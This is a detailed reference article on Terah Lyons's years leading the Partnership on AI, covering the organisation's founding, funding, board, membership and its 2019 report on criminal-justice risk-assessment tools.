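# Terah Lyons as founding executive director of the Partnership on AI, 2017–2021

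## The October 2017 appointment and the organisation Lyons joined

On 17 October 2017 the Partnership on AI (PAI) named Terah Lyons, a former technology policy adviser in the Obama White House, as its first executive director. PAI is a nonprofit that large technology companies set up in 2016 to work out good practice in artificial intelligence with universities and civil society groups. Lyons led its staff and reported to its board until the end of January 2021.

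The Partnership on AI (PAI) announced Lyons as its Founding Executive Director a year after it was founded. It already had a board, a set of aims and 32 member organisations, which it calls Partners, but the title was fair because VentureBeat later described her as its first hire.

### How PAI began

According to eWeek's *Google, Facebook, Other Tech Giants Form AI Partnership*, research scientists at the founding companies had been talking for about a year, and during 2016 they began discussing a joint nonprofit. On 28 September 2016, Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft announced the Partnership on Artificial Intelligence to Benefit People and Society at IBM's Watson headquarters in New York. Parloff (2016), in *AI Partnership Launched by Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM, and Microsoft*, counted five companies, as most reporters did, because Google had owned the London laboratory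 DeepMind since 2014.

In their launch statement, preserved in TelecomTV's *Industry leaders establish partnership on AI best practices* (2016), the companies promised to contribute money and research, publish PAI's work under an open licence and give outsiders as many board seats as they took themselves. They also said that PAI did not intend to lobby governments. PAI's interim co-chairs were Eric Horvitz, who ran Microsoft's research laboratory in Redmond, and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind. *The Biggest Companies in AI Partner to Keep AI Safe* (Conn, 2016) lists the other leaders as Greg Corrado of Google, Ralf Herbrich of Amazon, Yann LeCun of Facebook and Francesca Rossi of IBM.

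Horvitz explained the motive for the partnership in Xconomy's *Tech Giants’ Partnership To Explore Ethics, Societal Impacts of AI*. He said that plentiful data, stronger computers and better algorithms had transformed AI within five to seven years, and that companies were now competing for slight advantages in accuracy while research into social and ethical questions had fallen behind. Horvitz promised a "fiercely independent" nonprofit, though its founders were funding it and did not disclose how much they had pledged.

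In *Announcing the Partnership on AI to Benefit People & Society*, Suleyman (2016) wrote of new models of collaboration and accountability. The Guardian's *'Partnership on AI' formed by Google, Facebook, Amazon, IBM and Microsoft* (2016) gave readers a reason to be wary of the word "accountability". Google had promised an AI ethics board when it bought DeepMind, but two and a half years later outsiders could not tell who sat on it or whether it had ever met. Suleyman answered that PAI would complement that board, not replace it.

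The Guardian's reporter also noted that Apple and OpenAI were absent. In January 2017, PAI announced that Apple had joined as a founding member and said that it had been collaborating since before the launch. MacDailyNews printed the statement in full in *Apple joins Google, Amazon, IBM, Microsoft in Artificial Intelligence research group* (2017). Dario Amodei, an OpenAI researcher, joined the board at the same time, as one of six members from outside the founding companies.

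In the MacArthur Foundation's *Leveraging Diversity to Advance Beneficial AI*, Horvitz later recalled that the founders had wanted a sense of democratic process, with civil society, industry, academia and philanthropy in balance. The foundation had an employee on PAI's first full board. But the founders had promised an equal split of board seats on the first day, so Horvitz was not inventing the intention afterwards.

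Journalists were slower to see PAI as a body that might set standards. Vanian (2017), in *Apple Is Now a Member of a Big Artificial Intelligence Group*, described a group focused on spreading the message that AI can do good. Public education was in fact only one of four goals. Lyons (2018), in *Written Testimony of Terah Lyons*, set them out for a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives six months after taking the job:

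- to develop and share best practices for researching, testing and fielding AI;
- to provide an open platform where researchers, companies, officials and civil liberties advocates could talk to one another directly;
- to advance public understanding of AI, its costs included;
- to find and encourage ambitious projects that use AI for social benefit.

Partners also subscribe to eight tenets, which Lyons appended to the testimony. Most are promises of effort, with verbs like "seek" and "strive". The firmest commits Partners to opposing uses of AI that would violate human rights or international conventions. The tenets include no penalty for a Partner that breaks them.

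PAI sorted its subject matter into six areas, which it called Thematic Pillars. The Partnership on AI's *About Us* page describes them roughly as follows:

- Safety-Critical AI: systems in settings such as healthcare and transport, where a mistake can kill.
- Fair, Transparent, and Accountable AI: hidden biases in data and design that can shut whole groups out of jobs, financial services or education, and methods for making systems explain their inferences.
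- AI, Labor, and the Economy: the work that automation destroys and creates, and how to share the gains.
- Collaborations Between People and AI Systems: tools that help a doctor diagnose or a driver avoid a crash, and ways of letting the person know how confident the system is.
- Social and Societal Influences of AI: effects on privacy, democracy, criminal justice and human rights, including the risk that personalised recommendations manipulate people.
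- AI and Social Good: projects in education, housing, public health and sustainability, some of them long shots.

The list covers nearly all of AI policy, so it gave a new director almost no guidance about where to begin. One of the first jobs PAI gave Lyons was to choose priorities within each Pillar.

### A year without a director

PAI had planned to have an executive director from the start. MediaPost's *Amazon, Google, Facebook, IBM, Microsoft Announce AI Partnership* recorded that on launch day PAI's website described a director who would run daily operations and work closely with the board. Under the January 2017 statement, the board would set direction and appoint the director, while an Executive Steering Committee would commission and evaluate the work. The board first met on 3 February in San Francisco. AppleInsider reported only that it would name a director "at some point".

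On 16 May 2017 the Partnership on AI was still "in the process of identifying" an executive director. That day it admitted 22 organisations: eight companies, including Intel, Salesforce and Sony, and 14 nonprofits, including Human Rights Watch, UNICEF and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. The board had also agreed on four initiatives at a two-day retreat in Chicago. These were Working Groups to research and formulate best practices, a fellowship for people at nonprofits who wanted to work on AI, a prize for the best paper on AI and society, and a series of "Grand Challenges" on long-term social problems.

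In Xconomy's *Partnership on AI Adds Corporate, NGO Members, Charts Initial Course* (2017), Benjamin Romano wrote that PAI was missing big pieces, listing an executive director first. Romano also counted seven Pillars, perhaps because PAI kept a further category for projects that fitted none of the six. Romano wondered how much influence the nonprofits would have over best practices that might conflict with the companies' business interests. Nobody could yet say, since PAI had not produced any.

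In the autumn of 2017, PAI had ambitious plans and many supporters, but nobody working full-time to carry out the plans. It had no steering committee. Its Working Groups were planned but not yet operating, and the ten-year timeline PAI published in 2026 lists the first of them under 2018.

### Lyons at the White House

Lyons's previous job consisted largely of getting institutions to talk to one another about AI. She had been policy adviser to Megan Smith, the US Chief Technology Officer, in the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the president on scientific matters. Her official biography, attached to the 2018 testimony, mentions robotics, the integration of drones into American airspace, automated vehicles and diversity in the technology industry. Her work on the Future of Artificial Intelligence Initiative, which PAI says she co-directed, mattered most to PAI.

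The initiative ran through 2016. OSTP held five public workshops with universities and other hosts, and in June it asked the public how the United States should prepare for AI. Felten and Lyons (2016) announced in September that OSTP had received 161 responses from individuals, academics, nonprofits and companies, and OSTP published them all. The first report followed on 12 October.

*Terah Lyons*, a short biography from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, credits Lyons with leading policy on AI, including the first federal domestic strategy for it. "Leading" is somewhat generous. The subcommittee list in the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) is more reliable, because it dates from the time and wasn't written to introduce her to an audience. It names her as executive secretary of the subcommittee that developed the report. Ed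 Felten, the deputy chief technology officer, and Michael Garris of the National Institute of Standards and Technology co-chaired the subcommittee. Still, its members came from 20 federal departments and agencies, from the Department of Labor to the CIA, and seven offices of the president's own staff, so serving as its executive secretary was thorough training in coordination.

The subcommittee was cautious about regulation in the October report. It said that when AI is added to a product the government already regulates, such as a car or an aircraft, officials should first ask whether the existing rules cover the risk, and adapt them if they do not. They should also look for ways to limit the burden on useful innovation. The subcommittee wanted the government to fund AI research under a separate strategic plan, monitor progress abroad, and train a larger and more diverse workforce. On fairness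 and safety, it said practitioners should be able to show why unintended failures are unlikely, and could learn how from people who build aircraft and power plants. It also wanted students to learn ethics, but thought this was not enough without technical tools for putting ethics into practice.

Most of this concerned systems already in use or close to it. In their covering letter, Smith and the president's science adviser, John Holdren, called it very unlikely that machines would broadly match human intelligence within 20 years. The report also gave some attention to the longer term. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of highly capable AI, called the outcome very promising in *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016), because OSTP had recommended investment in research on longer-term capabilities and how to manage them.

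The White House published the second report, *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy*, on 20 December 2016. It told policymakers to prepare for five effects: higher productivity, demand for different skills, an uneven impact across regions and wage levels, churn in the job market, and some loss of jobs, at least in the short run. It listed drivers and cashiers among those whose work would disappear or change, but said that the size and speed of the other effects could not be predicted. Its three strategies were to invest in AI, to educate people for the jobs of the future, and to support workers through the transition so that growth would be widely shared. The full text called for "aggressive policy action" to help the people who would lose out.

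The two reports were mainly concerned with safety, fairness and labour. These are also the subjects of three of PAI's six Pillars, and PAI would form its first Working Groups on them. Lyons was therefore familiar with the questions, but she was moving from a White House office that could address recommendations to federal agencies to an organisation whose Partners were free to ignore its advice.

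Lyons left the government in March 2017, two months after the change of president, and became a technology policy fellow at Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser. Before working at the White House, she held a Harvard engineering fellowship in Cape Town and worked at Harvard's Center for Public Leadership. The biographies PAI issued list policy and research posts but no earlier job leading an organisation.

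### The announcement, the new Partners and the essay

There seems to be no public account of how the board searched for a director or why it chose Lyons. PAI's announcement of the appointment describes her record and lists three tasks for PAI under her leadership: creating a "diverse steering committee of cross-sector advisors", setting priorities within each Thematic Pillar, and establishing working groups to study and formulate best practices. Very little of this was new, since the founders had promised a steering committee in January and the board had settled on Working Groups in May. PAI therefore wanted its director to carry out existing plans.

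The 21 new Partners brought the total to 53. Seventeen were nonprofit or academic bodies. Amnesty International and Article 19, which defends freedom of expression, came from the human rights field. The AI Now Institute studies the social effects of AI, while the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Life Institute are more concerned with keeping advanced systems safe. The others were:

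- the Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional society for computer scientists;
- university groups at Princeton, Oxford, Santa Clara, Tufts, Washington, University College London and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology;
- the Hastings Center, which works on bioethics;
- Fraunhofer IAO, a German applied research institute;
- Doteveryone and the Omidyar Network.

Only four companies joined: Accenture, Affectiva, Element AI and NVIDIA.

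Before the intake, PAI had 15 companies (counting Google and DeepMind separately) and 17 other Partners. Afterwards it had 19 companies and 34 others. The board still divided its seats equally between the two sides, so the nonprofits did not gain control. But Lyons would answer to a membership in which most organisations had no AI products to sell, and some existed largely to criticise companies that did.

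Lyons met PAI's board and the Partners' representatives almost at once. PAI said they would gather in Berlin the following week to begin on the tasks in the announcement. Xconomy's *Partnership on AI Taps Obama Administration Tech Adviser as Director* called the gathering an inaugural workshop to determine research themes. PAI's 2026 timeline describes it as the first All Partners Meeting, which established the organisation's core values. Both descriptions may be right, but PAI lacked research themes in 2017, and according to its timeline, the first Working Groups did not set their priority topics until 2018.

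On the day of the announcement, Lyons published an essay on Medium, which Xconomy quoted at length. She wrote that people now took it for granted that AI would have dramatic effects, but it was "still largely unclear" what form these would take, good or bad. Her main example of harm was discrimination. A system that was badly implemented or trained on poor data could treat groups of people differently and harm those who were already marginalised. She added that algorithms were already helping to decide medical diagnoses, the price of car insurance and the risk scores of criminal defendants.

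Lyons then complained that the ability to measure the consequences of these systems, and the quality of the data that went into them, was "still immature". If she was right, a company could deploy a harmful system in good faith and not find out, and an outside critic would have trouble proving the harm. That is a good argument for the shared research and common standards PAI had promised, but a weaker one where a company knows about a harm and profits from it. Lyons thought the moment was critical because the technology was advancing quickly while the laws and policies for it were still taking shape. She expected the work to need an effort across sectors and borders over the coming years.

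## How PAI got its own staff, money and board

On 18 April 2018 Lyons told the House subcommittee that PAI was an independent organisation whose Partners would contribute to its decisions together but "never individually dictate" them. This narrow promise meant that no single company could give PAI orders, but several might still get their way by acting together, and Lyons had just said that the Partners determined PAI's activities. Whether PAI could keep the promise would depend on its staff, funding and board.

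Lyons also repeated the founders' claim that PAI did not lobby, although it hoped to be a resource for policymakers. The Partnership on AI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2020 (Form 990, the public tax return that US nonprofits file each year) lists zero for lobbying. But the form counts only attempts to influence legislation, and PAI wanted broader influence. It advertised for a director of policy who could put its work into practice through public education, "advocacy, and other mechanisms".

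### Staff

On 26 January 2018, PAI advertised for a chief operating officer, a director of research, a director of partnerships and a program associate, all reporting to Lyons in San Francisco (Partnership on AI, 2018). Until they arrived, Lyons had very few people to help her look after a large membership. A second call later that year added a director of policy and a head of communications, and the chief operating officer's job was still open. Candidates for the policy post needed at least ten years in technology policy. PAI preferred people who had brought groups with different views together to work through complex issues. It could not sponsor visas, even though it had members around the world.

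The senior team was not complete until Lyons had been in the job for 17 months. Julia Rhodes Davis joined in August 2018 to run partnerships, and Peter Eckersley joined in September to run research. Samir Goswami became chief operating officer on 2 November, according to the list of press releases on the Partnership on AI's *Content Type* page. Lisa Dyer became director of policy on 14 March 2019, according to the announcements on its *Workstream* page.

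PAI grew quickly after that. *Partnership on AI Announces New Partners at Annual Meeting in London*, an article apparently from 2019 by AI and Faith, one of PAI's Partners, put the staff at over twenty. PAI reported 38 employees for 2020, but that number includes everyone it employed at any point in the year, so it probably had fewer at any one time. Staff costs, including benefits, rose from $4.0 million in 2019 to $5.7 million in 2020, about two-thirds of its spending.

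PAI paid Eckersley $227,921 in 2019, slightly more than the $223,563 it paid Lyons, according to ProPublica's *Partnership On Ai To Benefit People And Society*, a page that collects data from PAI's tax returns. The page doesn't list Eckersley or Davis among the best-paid staff for 2020, so both had probably left before the end of that year. But PAI still had its own researchers, including Alice Xiang, who led its work on fairness, transparency and accountability.

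Having its own staff mattered for PAI's independence. A researcher on PAI's payroll could write something that Amazon or Facebook disliked without risking a job there, while an employee lent to PAI by a company could not be so sure. But PAI's own staff may not have done most of its work. According to AI and Faith, PAI worked mainly through task forces of people from the Partner organisations, and the staff served those task forces.

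This arrangement favoured Partners that could spare people. Lyons acknowledged in the 2018 testimony that much of the work was voluntary and that civil society groups had particular trouble supporting it. PAI was developing a program to help them. Some of that help appears in the 2020 return, which lists $12,500 each to WITNESS, a human rights group, and the American Psychological Association as sponsorship for co-chairs, and $20,000 to First Draft News as an honorarium for nonprofit participation. These payments totalled $45,000, about half of one percent of the year's spending. They were a sensible use of money, but too small to let a small charity take part on equal terms with Microsoft.

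### Money

PAI had money well before it had staff. The table gives ProPublica's figures in millions of dollars. Net assets are what an organisation owns minus what it owes, which is roughly a nonprofit's reserves. The last column divides net assets by that year's spending.

| Year | Revenue | Spending | Net assets at year end | Months of spending covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 7.45 | 0.83 | 6.63 | 96 |
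| 2018 | 10.25 | 2.99 | 13.89 | 56 |
| 2019 | 6.14 | 7.25 | 12.78 | 21 |
| 2020 | 7.72 | 8.48 | 12.02 | 17 |
| 2021 | 6.02 | 8.48 | 9.56 | 14 |
| 2022 | 6.58 | 8.00 | 8.14 | 12 |
| 2023 | 6.46 | 8.00 | 6.59 | 10 |
| 2024 | 9.02 | 8.37 | 7.24 | 10 |

In its first two years, PAI took in $17.7 million and spent $3.8 million. Much of this money probably came from the founding companies. PAI's *Transparency and Governance* page attributes its original support to multi-year grants from Apple, Amazon, Facebook (now Meta), Google/DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft. American nonprofits often have to record a multi-year grant as income when the donor commits to it, so the fall in revenue in 2019 doesn't necessarily mean the companies had lost interest.

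At the end of 2020, a month before Lyons left, PAI's reserves could cover about 17 months of spending at that year's rate, or about 15 months without the $1.3 million that donors had restricted to particular purposes. PAI held about $11 million in cash. If a founding company had stopped funding PAI over a report it disliked, PAI could have kept its staff for more than a year while looking for other donors.

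This protection was limited because the reserves were shrinking. PAI spent more than it received in each of Lyons's last two full years and continued to do so until 2023. It needed its donors to renew, and they presumably knew it. PAI may not have thought the reserves generous, since in 2020 it also had a $537,495 loan from the Paycheck Protection Program, a federal scheme to keep people employed during the pandemic. Even large reserves would not have enabled PAI to make a company take its advice or remain a Partner.

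The Partnership on AI had to report its larger donors for 2020, but the public copy of the filing omits their names. Fourteen donors gave $7.05 million of the $7.29 million PAI received in contributions. The largest gift was $1.1 million, about 13% of that year's spending. Losing that donor would have hurt, but PAI could have survived it, so "never individually dictate" was a reasonable claim about its funding. Losing several large donors at once would have been much more serious.

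Seven of the fourteen gifts were exactly $400,000, which looks like a standard rate. Nothing in the return shows that these gifts came from the seven founding companies, counting Apple and DeepMind, and PAI treats Google and DeepMind as one donor in its funding statement.

Once the board admits a for-profit Partner, the company contributes to the Partnership on AI (PAI) every year. PAI classes its main corporate funding as general support, which companies cannot earmark for particular projects. It says this is to prevent undue influence on its agenda. The rule is good because it stops a company from paying for a study of its own choosing, but a company that dislikes PAI's work can still give less the next year.

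More recent figures suggest a broader funding base. In 2024 PAI had its first surplus since 2018. Its *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for that year also includes a test of how much a charity depends on a few donors. The test counts each private donor's gifts only up to 2% of the charity's total support over five years, a cap of about $700,000 for PAI. PAI's "public support" was 52%, above the one-third a charity needs to pass automatically.

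According to the Partnership on AI's *PAI annual report 2025* (2026), companies provided 53% of revenue and philanthropy 47%. The report gives no dollar totals. Fundraising made up 8% of spending, whereas PAI reported no fundraising costs in 2020. Administration fell from 37% of spending in 2020 to 13%, if both figures count it the same way. The high share in 2020 is not surprising, because Lyons was paying to set up an organisation.

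### Board

The Partnership on AI wrote the founders' promise of an equal split between companies and outsiders into its bylaws. Even if all its members vote together, neither side can pass a decision without at least one vote from the other.

Company directors and outside directors got their seats differently. According to the Partnership on AI's *PAI Announces New Institutional Board Directors* (2018), the founding companies' directors serve limited terms "on behalf of their institutions", so a company can change its director and keep its seat. The first outside directors joined as individuals. Gershgorn, in *A massive AI partnership is tapping civil rights and economic experts*, reported that the existing board had selected them for their expertise and that their organisations had not yet formally joined. Because that board came from the founding companies, the companies chose the people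 who were meant to balance them. They did not choose only likely allies, since one of the six came from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which litigates over privacy and free speech.

To check the balance name by name, one has to combine the lists in the tax returns with PAI's announcements and the employers listed on its *Meet the Team* page. Apple's first director was Tom Gruber, whom Campus Technology's *Apple, UC Berkeley, Arizona State U, Others Join Board* (2017) described as head of advancement for the Siri voice assistant.

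| Seat | End of 2017 | End of 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Ralf Herbrich | Prem Natarajan |
| Apple | Tom Gruber | Jerremy Holland |
| Facebook | Yann LeCun | Joaquin Quiñonero Candela |
| Google/DeepMind | Mustafa Suleyman | Thore Graepel |
| IBM | Francesca Rossi | Francesca Rossi |
| Microsoft | Eric Horvitz | Eric Horvitz |
| Outside | Carol Rose (ACLU) | Carol Rose (ACLU) |
| Outside | Eric Sears (MacArthur Foundation) | Eric Sears (MacArthur Foundation) |
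| Outside | Jason Furman (economist) | Jason Furman (Harvard) |
| Outside | Dario Amodei (OpenAI, then a nonprofit) | Angela Glover Blackwell (PolicyLink) |
| Outside | Rao Kambhampati (Arizona State University) | Ayanna Howard (academic) |
| Outside | Deirdre Mulligan (University of California, Berkeley) | Rebecca Finlay |

The split was six to six in both years, but only if Finlay is included in 2020. ProPublica's list of 11 directors for that year omits her, and the front page of the return gives the total as ten. Finlay joined the board in February 2020 and later became PAI's chief executive, so PAI may have left her off a list of unpaid directors that it drew up afterwards.

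The board may have lost its balance between company and outside directors in the interim. The 2018 return lists six directors from the founding companies and only three outsiders: Rose, Sears and Furman. It omits Amodei, Kambhampati and Mulligan. PAI then added three outsiders, exactly the number needed to fill the gap. Two joined in May 2019 and Finlay joined in February 2020. The Partnership on AI's *Welcoming New PAI Board Members* (2019) praised Blackwell, who joined in May, for experience in nonprofit governance. If the 2018 list is right, company directors outnumbered outsiders two to one for a time, and PAI did not meet its own rule.

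The list could be wrong, however. PAI announced in November 2018 that the two sides had equal numbers, and its returns contain mistakes. The 2017 return names Holland and Candela, who didn't replace Gruber and LeCun until almost a year after that year ended.

Google and DeepMind share a seat that supposedly rotates each year, but every return under Lyons lists someone from DeepMind, first Suleyman and then Graepel. Google's turn seems to have come in 2021, with Greg Corrado.

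The returns for 2017 to 2019 also list a treasurer, Verity Harding, and a secretary, Frank Torres, but don't give their employers. Both were probably non-voting officers, since the 2017 board had six members on each side without them. Their employers still matter, because a treasurer has influence over a budget even without a vote.

PAI's 2020 Form 990 describes all ten voting directors as "independent", a word Lyons used in a different sense in Congress. On the form, a director counts as independent if the nonprofit does not pay them as an employee and they have no significant business dealings with it. An Apple employee who receives nothing from PAI can easily qualify, even while representing Apple on the board. The label is evidence that directors were not enriching themselves at PAI's expense, but it shows very little else.

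PAI's conflict-of-interest policy had a similar gap. A director with a financial interest in a proposed deal had to disclose that interest and leave the room for the vote. But the policy mainly concerned transactions, and may not have covered a director from Facebook voting on whether PAI should study Facebook's products.

The division of powers gave Lyons's staff better protection. The board approves the Partnership on AI's overall research framework and strategy, but directors do not decide what a project finds, even when the findings go against the founding companies' profits. This protects conclusions much better than it protects the choice of subject, because the board can still decline to approve a strategy that would lead to an unwelcome report. The board also decides which organisations may join, and it set Lyons's salary, which was $240,516 in 2020.

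Horvitz, of Microsoft, chaired the board throughout Lyons's time, with Sears of the MacArthur Foundation as vice chair. Both still held those posts in 2023. Horvitz welcomed the new directors when the Partnership on AI added three, including Ben Coppin of DeepMind and William Covington of the University of Washington.

The Partnership on AI now has a larger board and a smaller staff. For 2024 it reported 28 employees and 19 voting directors, 17 of them independent by the tax definition. The nineteenth director is probably Finlay, since the tax return lists 18 others. Rossi of IBM was still serving after seven years. The ACLU was still represented too, by Esha Bhandari, a deputy director of its speech, privacy and technology project, whom the partnership had appointed in a round of six new directors.

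Horvitz is not on the 2024 list. The Partnership on AI most recently named Christina Colclough, Helen King and Roslyn Docktor as directors, and Holland of Apple welcomed them. Holland appears to be the new chair, which would mean the post has passed from one founding company to another.

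## How the membership and programs grew

PAI had 53 Partners when it appointed Lyons and still had only a little over 50 when she testified to Congress in April 2018. Most of its growth under her came in the next eighteen months. In *The Partnership on AI*, Heer (2018), a University of Washington computer scientist who represented the Association for Computing Machinery at PAI, counted over 70 Partners in nine countries. In November 2018, the Centre for Internet and Society's *Building a Community of Practice* reported more than 80.

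Sources differ on the size of the Partnership on AI (PAI) in September 2019. Wired reported 89 members in 13 countries, while PAI's *New Partners To Bolster Perspective For Responsible AI* (2019) gave 100 in 12 countries. PAI had just admitted 11 organisations, so Wired was evidently using the earlier total, and one of the country counts is probably a mistake. The new members included the accountancy firm EY, the Canadian broadcaster CBC, Samasource, which labels training data, and United for Respect, which organises shop and service workers. The Mozilla Foundation also joined, two years after Lyons had been a Mozilla fellow.

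The total then stopped growing. At the end of 2020 the Partnership on AI had 98 Partners: 52 nonprofits, 26 academic bodies, 17 companies and three media organisations. The number of companies had fallen slightly since October 2017, while the rest of the membership had more than doubled. The comparison is rough because PAI sometimes counts Google and DeepMind as one. Lyons made PAI much broader but did not extend its reach into industry, where its best practices would have to take effect. The membership also remained mostly North American. In its 2021 annual report, PAI listed 68 Partners in the United States and Canada and 15 in Europe.

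Growth resumed after she left. The Partnership on AI's *Annual Report 2024* gives 128 Partners in 16 countries, and by July 2026 the organization had more than 150 (Partnership on AI, 2026). These totals don't show the considerable turnover in membership. The Partnership on AI's *Annual Report 2025* lists none of the four companies that joined in October 2017. It also omits Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, but still lists the ACLU, Article 19 and UNICEF.

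### Baidu

On 16 October 2018 the Partnership on AI admitted Baidu, the Chinese search company. PAI called it the first member from China, although the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology had joined a year earlier. Lyons said that a conversation about AI's future was incomplete without China. PAI said Baidu's admission began its "entrance into China" and promised to add more Chinese members.

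Baidu left in 2020. According to *Baidu Leaves Partnership on AI*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, it had been the only Chinese member, so Wired was wrong when it reported in 2019 that the Partners included several Chinese companies. Baidu said it left because of the membership fee and its own finances. For-profit Partners reportedly paid a few hundred thousand dollars, which is consistent with the series of $400,000 gifts in PAI's tax return for that year. But Baidu's revenue in 2019 was $15.4 billion, about 38,000 times the size of one of those gifts. Experts thought tension between the United States and China had more to do with the decision. This seems more likely, though a company under financial pressure may cut small expenses too.

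PAI has since found other ways to include Chinese views. In 2025 it welcomed ten organisations, including Concordia AI, a social enterprise with offices in Beijing and Singapore. Concordia AI advises AI companies on safety, but it cannot make commitments on behalf of large Chinese developers.

### From a subject to a publication

The Partners helped choose PAI's first subjects. According to Heer, discussions in Berlin in October 2017 and later member surveys led to three Working Groups. Partners chose which groups to join, and each group had one co-chair from a company and one from a nonprofit or university. PAI announced the launches over a month in spring 2018, and its *Working Group Charters* names the co-chairs.

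| Working Group | Launch announced | Co-chairs |
|---|---|---|
| AI, Labor, and the Economy | 25 April 2018, New York | Elonnai Hickok (Centre for Internet and Society), Michael Chui (McKinsey) |
| Fair, Transparent, and Accountable AI | 10 May 2018, London | Ed Felten (Princeton), Verity Harding (DeepMind) |
| Safety-Critical AI | 24 May 2018, San Francisco | Peter Eckersley (Electronic Frontier Foundation), Ashish Kapoor (Microsoft) |

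Felten had worked with Lyons at the White House, and Eckersley soon joined PAI's staff. Harding is presumably the treasurer listed in PAI's tax returns, which would mean that an employee of a founding company held that post.

The fairness group began with 70 representatives, according to the Partnership on AI's *"Fair, Transparent, and Accountable AI" Working Group launches in London*, and the three working groups together involved over 150 people. Each group's members and co-chairs wrote a charter to set its scope, and PAI published the charters on 1 August 2018. The safety charter, *Safety-Critical AI*, includes questions about who defines what it means for a technology to be safe, how developers should choose the values they build into a system, and how anyone can measure success. These are good questions, but too broad for a group of volunteers to settle.

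The fairness group was more specific, setting up four projects at its first meeting: introductory papers on fairness, transparency and accountability; case studies; technical contests; and a study of how to bring underrepresented communities into technology policy. PAI's staff oversaw the selection of projects, managed them and did much of the writing, which gave Lyons's office considerable influence over what a group produced. The best-known publication involving the fairness group, on criminal justice, was not one of the four original projects.

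Two more groups followed in November 2018. One dealt with collaboration between people and AI systems. The other dealt with AI's social influences, and the Partnership on AI (PAI) decided to start with synthetic media. By 2020 this work had become a program on media integrity, which joined First Draft, a nonprofit that studies misinformation, in publishing 12 principles for labelling manipulated media. The labour group had launched first but moved slowly, and in autumn 2020 PAI was still gathering 23 thinkers to identify the main topics for study.

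PAI also did its own research. Its staff interviewed organisations that used "explainable" AI, meaning methods for showing why a model gives a particular answer. They found that most of these organisations used the methods to help engineers debug models, not to inform the people the models affected. This was useful to know because companies often present explanations as a form of public transparency. Five research fellows took part in PAI's work in 2019, and for 2020 DeepMind paid for a fellowship to study why women and minorities leave AI teams. PAI's rule that companies should not earmark their main funding evidently still allowed a company to sponsor a particular study, in this case one on an unflattering subject for its own industry.

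### The report on risk-assessment tools

PAI's most substantial publication under Lyons was the *Report on Algorithmic Risk Assessment Tools in the U.S. Criminal Justice System*, published on 26 April 2019. VentureBeat described it as one of the first times PAI had taken a public position. California's Senate Bill 10 prompted the report. The law would have abolished cash bail and required courts to use statistical tools when deciding whom to hold before trial, but opponents forced a referendum, and voters rejected the law in November 2020.

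A risk-assessment tool combines facts about a defendant, such as age, criminal record and answers to a questionnaire, and weights each by how well it predicted an outcome in past cases. The outcome is usually a new arrest or a failure to appear in court. The tool converts the result into a score from one to ten, or a label such as "high risk", which a judge can consult. Many reformers supported these tools because they hoped fewer people would go to jail than under cash bail.

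PAI's first objection was that the tools learn from records of whom the police arrested, because nobody has a record of who committed crimes. Black Americans are much more likely than white Americans to be arrested for possessing marijuana, though the two groups use it at similar rates, so a tool that learns from arrests is partly predicting what the police will do. Toolmakers could correct for this with independent evidence such as surveys of crime victims, but PAI knew of no tool that did so.

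Leaving race out of the model does not solve the problem, because other facts serve as proxies for race. The widely used questionnaire for a tool called COMPAS asks how many of a defendant's friends have ever been arrested. PAI compared this to car insurance. If people who drive to parties have more accidents and also drive at night, an insurer that charges more for night driving will overcharge people who work night shifts.

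Two reasonable ideas of fairness also conflict mathematically. Calibration requires a score to mean the same thing for every group. Equal false positive rates require that people who are not rearrested have the same chance of a "high risk" label in every group. Suppose that police will rearrest 50 of 100 people in group A and 30 of 100 in group B. A tool labels 75 people in A and 25 in B "high risk", and in both groups 60% of those with the label are rearrested, against 20% of the rest. The tool is calibrated, but it labels 30 of the 50 people in A who are not rearrested (60%) and only 10 of the 70 in B (14%). As long as the groups' rearrest rates differ, no useful but imperfect tool can fully satisfy both ideas. PAI did not choose between them, but advised against any tool that did very badly on either.

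It set out ten requirements for responsible use:

1. Training data must measure what the tool is meant to predict.
2. Toolmakers must measure and reduce bias in the model.
3. A tool must not merge different predictions into one score. Someone who may miss a hearing for lack of transport needs a different response from someone who may be violent.
4. Users must be able to understand a prediction. In one five-level tool, only 35% of people at the top level missed court or were rearrested, where a judge might well assume at least 80%.
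5. Tools should show their uncertainty, since a 60% risk could mean anything from 55–65% to 30–90%.
6. Judges, lawyers and clerks must have training in a tool's limits.
7. Policymakers, not toolmakers, must decide how much risk justifies detention.
8. Researchers must be able to inspect designs and data, and governments must not use tools that hide behind trade secrets.
9. Courts must keep records that allow defendants to challenge a score.
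10. Jurisdictions must pay for independent audits and publish them.

PAI thought no existing tool would satisfy all ten requirements if governments set the standards properly. But it advised that jurisdictions could either stop using the tools to detain people until the problems were solved or try to improve them. In its view, they might reasonably use a score to release someone automatically, but should never use one to detain someone without a prompt individual hearing.

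The choice of comparison may be the most important part of the argument. Supporters of the tools usually compare them with judges and cash bail, which are also unfair, and a flawed tool may well be better than either. PAI urged legislatures to compare the tools with other reforms too. Text-message reminders, for example, make people more likely to come to court without requiring anyone to predict crime.

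PAI was less careful about whose opinion the report expressed. Staff wrote the text, and around 30 to 40 Partners, fewer than half of the membership, made suggestions or wrote parts of it. PAI rarely named the contributors to its papers and did not name them here, and it warned readers not to attribute the report to any particular member. Yet it also claimed to report the widely held views of AI researchers "as a whole", and repeated this in the headline of its press release, *Artificial Intelligence Research and Ethics Community Calls for Standards in Criminal Justice* (2019). It cited consultations and published research as support, but no survey. Anonymity probably made it easier for company employees to contribute. It also meant that no company had to defend the conclusions or explain why it disagreed with them.

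Eckersley gives a more modest account in *Report on Algorithmic Risk Assessment Tools in the U.S. Criminal Justice System*. The group agreed on the requirements and found that most current tools failed most of them, but could not agree on whether such tools would ever be appropriate. Even this much agreement was an achievement for a group that included both technology companies and civil liberties advocates. But the subject was easier for the founding companies than their own products would have been, because other organisations had developed the tools that PAI criticised by name, including COMPAS.

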